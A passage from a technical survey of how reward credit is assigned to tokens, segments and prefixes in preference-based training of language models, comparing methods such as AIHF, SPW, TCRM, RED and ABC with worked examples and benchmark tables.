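which raises the demonstration's score and lowers the policy's. The trainer multiplies this by a chosen weight and adds the usual update from a preference pair.

Li and colleagues argue that AIHF, which pools demonstrations and preferences, uses the data better than the usual sequence of fine-tuning on demonstrations and then applying preferences. In their example, two responses are equally good. Experts wrote each 50 times, but the first happened to win six of ten comparisons. In the usual sequence, fine-tuning gives the responses equal probabilities, and the preference step then multiplies the first response's odds by 6/4, so the policy writes it 60% of the time. AIHF pools all 110 observations, so its policy writes the first response 56/110, or about 51%, of the time.

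Pooling can also hide a real preference. If the first response had won nine of the ten comparisons, the usual sequence would give it 90%, while AIHF would give it 59/110, or 54%. The method treats the number of times experts wrote a response as evidence of its quality. This is reasonable if experts write better responses more often, but misleading if they have habits that readers dislike. Giving the demonstrations less weight would reduce the problem.

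One experiment used 10,000 preferred responses from Anthropic's HH dataset as demonstrations. The policy had 1 billion parameters and the responses came from models with 52 billion, so most of the preferred responses were probably better than what the policy could write. A separate reward model scored the results.

| Method | 5,000 preference pairs | 10,000 preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
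| Fine-tuning, then a reward model and PPO | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF variant that ranks demonstrations above the policy's responses | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Preferred responses can therefore work as demonstrations when the policy is weak enough. However, Li and colleagues set aside the loser paired with each of the 10,000 winners, and the table doesn't show whether training on the complete pairs would have worked as well.

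The differences were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model and a separate set of about 208,000 demonstrations. AIHF averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks, the variant that turns demonstrations into pairs averaged 64.5%, and DPO averaged 63.2%. The variant outperformed DPO in both experiments, but in the first it was no better than the usual sequence.

Both parts of the reward update depend only on total scores, so adding demonstrations this way still does not determine how to divide a response's score among its tokens.

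### Weighting steps by their similarity to a demonstration

In robotics, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a demonstration to decide which steps of a compared attempt should matter most. For every step in the attempt, their method, SPW, finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. It turns the distances into weights that add up to one, and replaces the attempt's total reward with a weighted sum:

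$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j/\tau)}, \qquad R = \sum_t w_t\, r_\phi(s_t, a_t)$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. With $\tau = 1$, three steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The Bradley-Terry loss then compares the weighted sums of two attempts.

Without these weights, the learned rewards in Gao and colleagues' example were almost flat over an attempt, while the true reward had clear peaks. They attribute this to the loss no longer separating two attempts once the winner is ahead, but the loss still separates them, only more weakly. A more likely reason is that the loss pushes up the reward of every step in the winner equally, so a single comparison provides no signal for favouring one step over another. SPW makes the push on each step proportional to $w_t$.

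Gao and colleagues tested several ways to combine one demonstration with 100 comparisons on eight simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a lid on a box. The table shows the average success rate over the eight tasks.

| Use of the demonstration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only comparisons | 45.3% |
| The policy imitates it before learning from comparisons | 41.5% |
| The reward model first learns to reward similarity to it | 21.9% |
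| Extra preference pairs rank it above ordinary attempts | 49.7% |
| It sets the weights of the steps (SPW) | 61.8% |

With 200 comparisons, SPW's average rose to 68.7%, while the method with extra pairs did worse on most tasks than with 100. Gao and colleagues think the extra pairs conflicted with the real preferences. They also used 200 human labels on two tasks, where SPW succeeded 56% and 70% of the time and the method with extra pairs succeeded 2% and 40% of the time.

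In a losing attempt, SPW gives the largest weights to the steps most like the expert's, so the loss lowers their reward the most. If a robot picks up the lid perfectly and then drops it, the reward for the good steps falls more than the reward for the mistake. The same steps gain reward when they appear in winning attempts, and SPW's success rates suggest that this usually outweighs the harm.

SPW would be harder to use for text. One demonstration of a robot task can serve for hundreds of comparisons because all attempts have the same goal, but a preference dataset for language may have a different task in every prompt. Distances between robot positions and movements are also easy to measure, while distances between texts have the same weakness as edit distance to a reference answer. A trainer would need a demonstration for each prompt, or a measure of similarity that works across prompts.

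### What each method requires

The table assumes an ordinary preference dataset, with two finished responses per prompt and one label.

| Method | Required inputs | What the preference dataset lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, or a reward learned from expert text alone | Responses good enough to imitate | Evidence that the winner is good, rather than just better than the loser |
| A reward that separates demonstrations from the policy's text | Demonstrations better than the policy's current responses, and new samples from the policy | The new samples, and evidence that the winners are better than them |
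| Prefix tree | Several responses per prompt from the current policy, with shared openings and scores on a common scale | Enough responses from the current policy, reliable shared openings and scores that are comparable between pairs |
| Prefix tree scored by a reward model | Preference pairs to train the reward model, and a new tree of responses from the policy | The new tree; the pairs can train the reward model, though its errors affect the credit |
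| Comparisons on tree-structured responses | Labels on pairs of responses that branch from a shared opening | Deliberate branching, and labels on the resulting pairs |
| Joint learning (AIHF) | Demonstrations, preference pairs and new samples from the policy | Separate demonstrations and new samples; winners can stand in for demonstrations if they are better than the policy's text |
| Step weighting (SPW) | Preference pairs, at least one demonstration of the task and a measure of distance between steps | The demonstration and a suitable measure of distance |

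## Reward models trained to score tokens, segments or prefixes

A standard reward model trained on preference pairs learns one score per response, at the last token, and its scores for unfinished text can be arbitrary. Several methods instead use the same pairs to train a network that scores every token, segment or prefix. The pairs alone do not determine these scores, so each method has to add an assumption.

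### Token rewards combined into one score

Yang and colleagues train a network to give each token a reward between 0 and 1. A function $f$ combines these rewards into a score $e$ for the whole response, and the loss compares the scores:

$$e_\phi(y) = f\big(r_\phi(s_1, y_1), \dots, r_\phi(s_T, y_T)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(e_\phi(y^c) - e_\phi(y^r)\big)$$

The loss also extends to rankings of several responses, treating each ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining response. For news summaries, ranking three samples instead of two raised the average of three ROUGE scores only slightly, from 32.52 to 32.63.

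The choice of $f$ is an assumption about what makes a text good. In the table, $C$ is the average length of the responses being compared, which keeps the scores on a similar scale to the sum, and $\beta$ controls how soft the maximum or minimum is.

| Function | Score of the response | Belief about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t r_t$ | Every token adds to it |
| Average | $\frac{C}{T}\sum_t r_t$ | It depends on the typical token, whatever the length |
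| Soft maximum | $C\beta \log \sum_t \exp(r_t/\beta)$ | A few key tokens matter most |
| Soft minimum | $-C\beta \log \sum_t \exp(-r_t/\beta)$ | The weakest tokens matter most |

Because all the rewards are positive, the sum favours long responses. Suppose a person prefers a response of 10 tokens that earn 0.6 each to a response of 20 tokens that earn 0.4 each. The sums are 6 and 8, so the model gives the preferred response only a 12% chance of winning. If the score is instead the average reward multiplied by $C = 15$, the scores are 9 and 6, and the chance rises to 95%. Training can correct the sum by lowering the rewards in the longer response, but the network then has to learn to offset length as well as judge quality.

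Yang and colleagues also offer the soft maximum and soft minimum as remedies for this bias, but both still depend on length. If all $T$ tokens earn the same reward $r$, the soft maximum is $C(r + \beta \log T)$. They set $\beta$ to 2, so doubling the length adds 1.39 inside the brackets, which is more than any difference in token rewards can offset. In the example, the soft maximum scores the short response 78 and the long one 96. The soft minimum instead favours short responses.

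The network, rather than any of the four functions, determines how the credit is divided among the tokens. It uses the same parameters for thousands of responses, so it can learn to give a higher reward to tokens that appear mostly in winning responses. The method assumes that such patterns reflect what a token contributes. If better summaries happen to begin with a person's name, names may earn a reward even if they did not make the summaries better.

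### What the token rewards added

The division matters because Yang and colleagues weight each token by its own reward alone. When no reference texts exist, they use these weights in a REINFORCE update with an entropy bonus. When references exist, they train the policy to imitate them but give more weight to tokens with higher rewards:

$$w_t = \frac{r_\phi(s_t, y_t)}{\sum_{j} r_\phi(s_j, y_j)}$$

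They also retrain the reward model on the policy's new samples during the first half of training.

An experiment compared token rewards with a version of the method that learns one score for the whole text. The preferences came from METEOR, an automatic metric. The table shows the average of three ROUGE scores for a small policy on two collections of news summaries.

| Reward | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
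|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole summary | 31.69 | 22.55 |
| Token rewards, soft maximum | 31.77 | 22.85 |
| Token rewards, sum | 32.37 | 23.33 |
| Token rewards, soft minimum | 32.49 | 23.67 |
| Token rewards, average | 32.63 | 23.71 |

Token rewards with the average gained about 1 point, and a larger policy gained 1.3 points on CNN/DailyMail. These differences are well above the variation between random seeds. But the policy was imitating reference summaries, so a reward for the whole summary could only make some references count more than others. Part of the gain may also come from making the token weights add up to one within each reference, which the whole-summary version doesn't do.

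Writing a short prompt for a text classifier is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues used sentiment classification of film reviews to compare their method with RLPrompt, which rewards only the finished prompt.

| Length of the prompt | RLPrompt | Token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| 10 tokens | 75.8% | 86.0% |
| 20 tokens | 65.2% | 80.9% |

The growing gap fits the idea that a single reward becomes noisier as more tokens share it, but Yang and colleagues did not tune RLPrompt for longer prompts. Both methods also did worse as prompts grew, and many of the long prompts from their own method mostly repeated words such as "Movie".

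### Rewards for segments

A token is often only part of a word, which makes it hard to judge by itself. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, show a token-level reward model giving high rewards to only some of the letters in words such as "meditation". They reward short segments instead. A new segment begins at token $y_t$ when the language model was uncertain about what to write there, which they measure by entropy:

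$$H(s_t) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\log \pi(a \mid s_t) > c$$

The cutoff $c$ is 1.75, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. Once a model has written the first token of "Siddhartha", the remaining tokens are almost certain, so they stay in the same segment. Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 gave segments of about three to seven words and worked better than a lower cutoff, which gave shorter segments.

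The reward model then learns from preference pairs as in Yang and colleagues' method, but it scores segments instead of tokens. The network again has to divide the credit among them. Yin and colleagues also assume that uncertain tokens mark the start of meaningful choices.

PPO also needs rewards on a suitable scale. Trainers commonly subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, but the typical reward of a segment depends on where it stands in the response. Yin and colleagues fit the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as functions of the relative position $p$, using linear regression, and normalise each segment's reward:

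$$\tilde r = \frac{r - \mu(p)}{\sigma(p)}$$

They then split $\tilde r$ equally among the segment's tokens. In tests with the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini, this normalisation mattered more than the choice of unit. With it, the policy reached a length-adjusted win rate of 31.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.3% to 20.3% with no normalisation or with a single mean and standard deviation for all positions. A single reward for the whole response gave 27.1%, so badly scaled segment rewards were worse than a sparse reward. The badly scaled rewards also led to longer responses, probably because adding a segment could earn a positive reward regardless of its content.

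The benefit of splitting a segment's reward equally among its tokens is less certain. Giving the whole reward to one token lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result to 26.0% but raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, another set of instructions, from 34.0% to 39.1%. However, the responses were 18% longer, and the Arena-Hard figures are not adjusted for length.

### Tokens, segments and whole responses compared

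The next table compares results by unit, using a separate reward model for each unit and PPO for training. Each cell gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard. Yang and colleagues added the Llama-3.1 results in a January 2025 update to their paper.

| Unit of reward | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Llama-3 fine-tuned (8B) | Llama-3.1 Instruct (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
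| No PPO | 18.89 / 25.1 | 16.31 / 10.4 | |
| Whole response | 27.05 / 31.3 | 21.20 / 18.7 | 40.77 / 36.6 |
| Sentence | 25.56 / 32.8 | | |
| Token | 27.82 / 27.2 | 23.84 / 26.0 | 45.81 / 49.3 |
| Segment | 31.05 / 34.0 | 25.11 / 30.4 | |

Token rewards beat a single reward on both 8-billion-parameter models, but on Phi-3-mini they lowered the Arena-Hard result. Segment rewards did best wherever Yin and colleagues tried them. However, their lead over token rewards on Llama-3 was only 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, roughly the sampling error for its 805 prompts.

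In a test on Phi-3-mini, Yin and colleagues used the segment reward model to give only one reward per response. The policy scored 27.15% on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as with a standard reward model. Learning segment rewards had therefore not made the reward model noticeably better at judging whole responses, and the improvement came from how PPO used the segment rewards. Some of that improvement may come from a change in the objective rather than better credit assignment, because the normalised rewards do not add up to the original score.

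The other version took segment rewards from a standard reward model. Its result fell to 14.39%, below the policy's result before training, and its average response shrank to 691 characters. A standard reward model can give arbitrary scores to unfinished text, and training on those scores made the policy worse.

In 2025, other researchers built a reward model that scores each sentence. An attention mechanism combines these scores into one for the whole response, so they could train the model with the Bradley-Terry loss. It beat a response-level model by 2.7% on RewardBench and outperformed all the baselines they tested on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues, however, found no clear gain from sentence rewards in an experiment that used a simpler design and also split text at commas and semicolons.

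Learned weights let the model treat some sentences as more important than others, but they also make the scores ambiguous. A sentence with a weight of 0.2 and a score of 5 contributes as much to the total as one with a weight of 0.5 and a score of 2. The method therefore relies on the network learning a sensible split between importance and quality, which cannot be checked from the comparisons.

### Prefixes that inherit the response's label

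Under the assumption of Rashid and colleagues, each prefix of a winner beats the equally long prefix of the loser, which gives a Bradley-Terry loss at every length $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y^c_{1:i}) - r_\phi(x, y^r_{1:i})\big)$$

Taken literally, the assumption is often false, since a winner can begin badly and recover. But the scores still have a clear meaning. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, two prefixes $p$ and $q$ satisfy

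$$\sigma\big(r_\phi(p) - r_\phi(q)\big) = P_{\text{data}}\big(\text{the response beginning with } p \text{ wins} \mid p, q\big)$$

If responses that begin with $p$ win 30 of the dataset's 40 comparisons against responses that begin with $q$, $p$ scores 1.1 points higher than $q$. The score reflects this win rate rather than the opening's own quality.

Rashid and colleagues use these scores to guide a frozen language model. At each position, the probability of the next token is

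$$\pi(y_t \mid s_t) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\exp\big(c\, r_\phi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix that ends in $y_t$ and $c$ sets the strength of the guidance. They prove that the resulting policy matches no single policy from preference training on full responses. To see why, imagine ordinary preference training on responses of exactly $t$ tokens. With a KL penalty of weight $1/c$, the best policy $\pi_t$ gives each such text the probability

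$$\pi_t(s_{t+1}) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})\exp\big(c\, r_\phi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing by the same formula for $t-1$ tokens gives

$$\frac{\pi_t(s_{t+1})}{\pi_{t-1}(s_t)} = \frac{Z_{t-1}}{Z_t}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\exp\big(c\,[r_\phi(s_{t+1}) - r_\phi(s_t)]\big)$$

At a given prefix, only $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ and $\exp(c\,r_\phi(s_{t+1}))$ vary with the next token. The guided probabilities are therefore proportional to the ratio of two policies, one for texts of $t$ tokens and one for texts of $t-1$ tokens. If both came from a single policy, the probability of a prefix would equal the sum of the probabilities of its continuations, but training does not ensure this.

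The difference can be large. In the earlier example, two openings have equal prefix scores, but A always leads to a total of 0 and B leads equally often to 3 or −3. Suppose the reference model chooses each opening half the time. With $c = 1$, guided generation does the same. A policy trained on full responses would choose B 91% of the time, because it weights A by $e^0 = 1$ and B by $(e^3 + e^{-3})/2 \approx 10.1$. Guided generation would reproduce that policy if each prefix score reflected such an average over all possible continuations, which is impractical to compute.

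Despite this mismatch, Rashid and colleagues found that their method, which does not train the language model, outperformed earlier ways of guiding generation and roughly matched PPO and DPO on three datasets.

### Scoring a prefix by its best ending

In a follow-up, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness of inherited labels. Their example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* has four responses to one prompt. The best response, $a_1$, shares its opening with two poor ones, $a_2$ and $a_3$, while a mediocre response $b$ has a different opening. The dataset contains three comparisons:

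| Comparison | Winner | Opening that inherits the win |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ against $b$ | $a_1$ | A |
| $b$ against $a_2$ | $b$ | B |
| $b$ against $a_3$ | $b$ | B |

Opening A wins only one of the three, so it scores lower than B, even though only A can lead to the best response. The scores depend on how often each ending appears in the dataset.

Averaging the final scores over a model's own continuations can produce the same reversal. In another of their examples, the reference model finishes one opening with a response worth 6 half the time and −6 otherwise, while another opening always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, although the first opening can lead to the better response. The follow-up therefore scores each prefix by its best possible ending, which requires

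$$V(s_t) = \max_{a} V(s_t, a)$$

Checking every ending would take far too long, so the network is trained to satisfy this rule one token at a time. The network also scores every possible next token at once, whereas the earlier method ran the reward model separately for each candidate. Generating a summary took 2.99 seconds instead of 19.4.

The best-ending rule suits guided generation if the guidance can find the good ending. Otherwise, the average may be a better forecast, since a policy that starts with the opening worth 6 or −6 could easily end up with −6. Like the edit-distance method, the rule doesn't account for how unlikely the policy is to write the best ending. It also takes a maximum over tens of thousands of tokens, so one overestimated token can raise the score of the whole prefix.

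### Predicting the final score from every prefix

Nikulkov uses an average rather than a win rate or a maximum. The method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), trains a reward model so that its output after any token predicts its score for the finished response. Let $v_t$ be the output after token $t$, so that $v_T$ is the final score. TCRM keeps the standard Bradley-Terry loss on $v_T$ and adds two terms for each response in the pair:

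$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(v_t - \operatorname{sg}[v_T]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\big(v_{t-1} - \operatorname{sg}[v_t]\big)^2$$

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{lookahead}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. Suppose the outputs for a three-token response are 1, 1.5 and 3. The lookahead term moves the first two outputs towards 3. The smoothness term moves 1 towards 1.5 and 1.5 towards 3, so information about the ending travels backwards one token at a time.

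The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the targets. If three responses share an opening and have final scores of 4, 2 and 0, the best prediction for that opening is 2. Reinforcement learning trains value networks in the same way. The return here is just the final reward, so the lookahead term corresponds to Monte Carlo value learning, which compares each prediction with the actual return, and the smoothness term corresponds to temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one.

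The missing information comes from an assumption about how responses continue. TCRM averages over the continuations in the preference dataset, which other models may have written, while a PPO value network predicts how the current policy will continue. Most prefixes occur only once in the dataset, so TCRM has to generalise from similar ones. It also trains its prefix scores to match its own final score, so any error in the final score carries over to them.

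Average score and win rate can rank prefixes differently. Suppose prefix A always leads to a score of 1, while prefix B leads to 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. B has the higher average, 2 against 1, so TCRM would score it higher. But responses that begin with B win 42% of comparisons with responses that begin with A, so the method with inherited labels would score A higher.

### Accuracy halfway through a response

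Standard reward models' accuracy was close to chance when comparing first halves, except at the largest sizes. The table shows how much TCRM improved this accuracy on held-out pairs from the Skywork dataset. For comparison, Nikulkov trained TC-λ, an earlier method that adds only one consistency term, on the same data.

| Base model | TCRM, whole response | TCRM, first half | TC-λ, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
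| Qwen3 0.6B | 84.2% | 63.5% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 78.1% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.4% | 74.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.6% | 88.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.6% | 88.9% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% | 84.7% | 71.7% |

Larger models generally did better, though not with every increase in size. The smoothness and lookahead terms worked better together than alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, first-half accuracy was 61.1% with only the smoothness term and 77.9% with only the lookahead term, each weighted as in the full method.

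Too much weight on these terms makes the final score less accurate. With only the lookahead term, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 lowered accuracy on whole responses from 92.7% to 72.8%. Nikulkov fixes the targets to limit this loss and reports that accuracy falls faster without this step. But in the published figures, accuracy at a weight of 1 was higher, at 83.8%, when the targets were free to move. Either the labels on those results are reversed or fixing the targets did not help.

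The high accuracy partly reflects the dataset. On the first halves of responses, a Llama-based TCRM model trained on Skywork was 84.6% accurate for Skywork data, 71.1% for UltraFeedback and 58.0% for Anthropic's HH data. On whole responses, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%. The prefix scores generalised about as well as the final scores, but neither was reliable on other preference datasets.

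Nikulkov also tested whether the prefix scores are averages of the final score. The errors became smaller later in the response, as they should. But when a prefix score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, which would not happen if the prefix scores were true averages. The prefix scores therefore understate how much the prefixes differ.

### Finding the first wrong step

The change in TCRM's output at each token can serve as that token's score. In one example, a response to a prompt for the first ten Fibonacci numbers gives 10 instead of 8. The output drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers over the correct 13, 21 and 34 that follow. This recovery is sensible for a prediction of the final score, but a label for the first mistake would count everything after the 10 as wrong.

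ProcessBench tests how well a model finds the first wrong step in solutions to math problems. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with a mistake and accuracy on solutions without one, and is low if either accuracy is low. The table gives averages over four sets of problems, from grade-school to olympiad level.

| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |
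| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Steps | 56.5 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness of the final answer | 44.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Steps | 42.1 |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral | Steps | 28.4 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | General preference pairs | 23.7 |

When trained on mathematical data using the correctness of final answers, TCRM scored higher than some models trained on step labels and slightly higher than the best log-ratio reward model (43.2). The version trained on general preference pairs scored about half as much, below every step-labelled model in Nikulkov's comparison. TCRM can therefore find some errors without step labels, but general preference data gave it little ability to do so in mathematics. The best step-labelled models still score much higher, though they also start from models specialised in mathematics.

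### One network for rewards and values

Since TCRM predicts the final score from every prefix, it can also replace the value network in PPO. Nikulkov tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs, either using one frozen TCRM network for both rewards and values or adding a low-rank adapter for the value predictions.

| Setup | Peak memory | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
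| TCRM with adapter | 54.9 GB | 67.7 s |
| Frozen TCRM | 54.8 GB | 54.1 s |

The frozen version saved 27% of the memory and 19% of the time. It also kept the policy closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence 26% lower than in standard PPO. A separate reward model gave the policies similar scores. Nikulkov used a language model to compare the policies directly only for the version with the adapter, which won 33.7% of 1,000 comparisons and lost 34.3%. The evidence for equal quality is therefore weaker for the frozen version, which is the one that saved time.

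A standard value network took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, whereas TCRM's predictions were useful from the start. Training only the standard network for the first 25 steps, with the policy frozen, worked worse than training both from the beginning, because the policy learned nothing during those steps.

These runs don't test whether TCRM assigns credit well, because Nikulkov set $\lambda$ to 1. With that setting, the predictions serve only as a baseline, so errors in them can add noise but can't change the average update. Using the changes in TCRM's output as token rewards would test this more directly, but Nikulkov leaves that to future work.

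## Token rewards extracted from models trained on whole responses

Training a reward model to score prefixes requires a new loss and a new training run. Other methods train on whole responses as usual and derive token rewards from the finished model. Some divide a standard reward model's score among the tokens. Others calculate rewards from the token probabilities of a policy trained directly on preference pairs.

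### Dividing one score among the tokens

A reward model computes its score from a weighted mixture of information at all positions in the text. The attention weights are the proportions in that mixture, and Chan and colleagues treat them as a guide to which tokens mattered. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights from the network's last layer and rescales them so that the weights $\alpha_t$ on the response's tokens add up to one. Each token then earns its share of the final score:

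$$r_t = \alpha_t\, r_\phi(x, y)$$

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the change in the reward model's output from one token to the next:

$$r_t = r_\phi(x, y_{1:t}) - r_\phi(x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Suppose a policy answers "What is 17 × 24?" with "It is 408.", the response scores 2, and the reward model outputs 0 for the prompt alone. The table shows how the two rules might divide the response's score.

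| Token | Attention weight | Reward by attention | Output after the token | Reward by change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| is | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 408 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | +2.1 |
| . | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.0 | | 2.0 |

Attention weights are never negative, so all the rewards from ABC have the same sign as the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore treats the good and bad parts of a response alike. The sign is also arbitrary, because Bradley-Terry training determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Subtracting 3 from every score for this prompt would leave all predicted preferences unchanged, but the response would score −1 and "408" would earn −0.6. RED avoids this problem because it subtracts each output from the next, which cancels the constant.

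### Whether the best policy stays the same

Both rules preserve the ranking of finished responses to a prompt. ABC's token rewards add up to the original score, and RED's add up to that score minus the reward model's output for the prompt alone, which is the same for every response to that prompt. The policy with the highest expected total is therefore the same as with a single reward at the end.

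Chan and colleagues give a different proof that presents ABC as potential-based shaping. Their potential for a prefix is the final score times the share of attention on the prefix's tokens. But a prefix doesn't determine the final score or the attention weights, so the same prefix can have different potentials in different responses. The proof works if the policy always completes a prefix in the same way, but the policy samples its completions during training.

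This matters because PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onward. Suppose a response needs one more token, and the policy can write X for a score of 3 or Y for a score of 2. If the reward model puts 50% of its attention on X but 90% on Y, then X gets a reward of 1.5 and Y gets 1.8. The rest of each score goes to earlier tokens, which are the same in both cases. PPO will therefore favour Y, even though it leads to the worse response.

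Chan and colleagues also describe a mixture that keeps part of the score for the last token. If half of the score stays on that token, X earns 2.25 and Y earns 1.9, which restores the correct order in this example.

RED avoids this problem because its reward for a token depends only on the text up to that token, so the rewards already received act as a baseline. In terms of potential-based shaping, the potential is the reward model's output for an unfinished response and zero for a finished one, as the guarantee requires.

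### Prefix scores that standard training leaves free

Li and colleagues treat the reward model's score for each prefix as an evaluation of the response so far. But Rashid and colleagues proved that standard training leaves these prefix scores unconstrained, so RED's token rewards may not accurately reflect which tokens were good, even though they add up to the correct total.

The token rewards still add up to the correct total, which limits the harm from arbitrary prefix scores. If each token's weight is the sum of all later rewards, these scores can add noise but can't change the average update. But with PPO's usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, a token's credit depends more on the rewards just after it and on the value network. That network has to predict the expected final score minus the reward model's output at each prefix, which is difficult if the output jumps by several points from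 one token to the next.

This may explain why Yin and colleagues got such a bad result with segment rewards from a standard reward model. Their normalisation changed the total reward, so arbitrary prefix scores could change which responses had the highest total.

An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the idea that a response's total reward matters more than how it is divided among the tokens. They added random noise to each token's reward, then subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's reward, which left the total unchanged. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards, the method still beat a single reward at the end.

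RED may help because it gives early tokens nearby rewards before PPO's value network is accurate. These rewards can be useful if the prefix scores contain even a little information. A reward model with better prefix scores, such as one trained with Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, should help more.

### What redistribution gained

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with giving a single reward at the end and with dividing the score equally among all tokens. The table shows the average reward during PPO training.

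| Task | Reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Helpful replies | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On the replies, giving each token an equal share of the reward achieved most of the gain without using information about which tokens mattered. Equal shares also helped with longer film reviews. When Chan and colleagues required up to 160 tokens, training with a single reward often collapsed, while training with equal shares or attention remained stable. A language model chose ABC's replies over those from ordinary PPO 69% of the time, but that comparison did not include equal shares.

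ABC did worse in the experiments of Li and colleagues, where the reward model scored its policies below those from ordinary PPO in all four comparisons. RED's policies scored above ordinary PPO in all six of its comparisons, but an independent judge, GPT-4, did not always favor them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each policy with the fine-tuned model from which training began. The last two columns show the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

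| Task and model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | Wins minus losses, PPO | Wins minus losses, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | 1.88 | 1.99 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 1.67 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

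GPT-4's evaluations showed a clear improvement in three cases and almost none in the other three. For LLaMA3 on questions, the learned reward score rose by 1.7 points, but GPT-4's evaluation barely changed. RED therefore helps PPO raise the learned score, but a higher score doesn't reliably mean a better response.

### Shapley values and shares for sentences

*SCAR* (2025) divides the score using Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score, taken over every order in which the parts of the response could be added. Suppose a response consists of an answer and an explanation and scores 2. The answer alone would score 1, the explanation alone 0, and an empty response 0. The answer adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The explanation adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second,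 so its value is 0.5.

Unlike attention weights, Shapley values can be negative, so they can penalise a bad passage in a good response. They add up to the response's score minus that of an empty response, which again preserves the ranking of finished responses. But the value of an early part depends on what comes later, so PPO can misjudge a choice, as it can with ABC. The calculation also needs scores for incomplete texts and covers every order in which the parts can be added. Four parts have 24 orders and 20 parts have more than two quintillion, so a practical method has to approximate.

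Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a noisy score too finely makes training unstable. They first divide the score among sentences, which are closer to the units people judge, and then divide each sentence's share among its tokens.

To find a sentence's share, they replace it with several alternatives and measure the changes in the score and in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This keeps the rest of the response in place, so the reward model never has to score a fragment. A regression then fits a vector $v_i$ that describes how the score responds to changes in sentence $i$. The shares come from a bargaining formula:

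$$u_i = \sum_j b_j \langle v_i, v_j\rangle, \qquad u_i b_i = 1, \qquad R_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\, r_\phi(x, y)$$

If the vectors of different sentences are unrelated, $u_i$ is the length of $v_i$. The share then depends on how strongly a sentence affects the score, but not on whether it helps or hurts. Suppose replacing one sentence lowers the score by 3 and an equally large change to another raises it by 1. With a total of 2, the first sentence earns 1.5 and the second earns 0.5, although the response would be better without the second.

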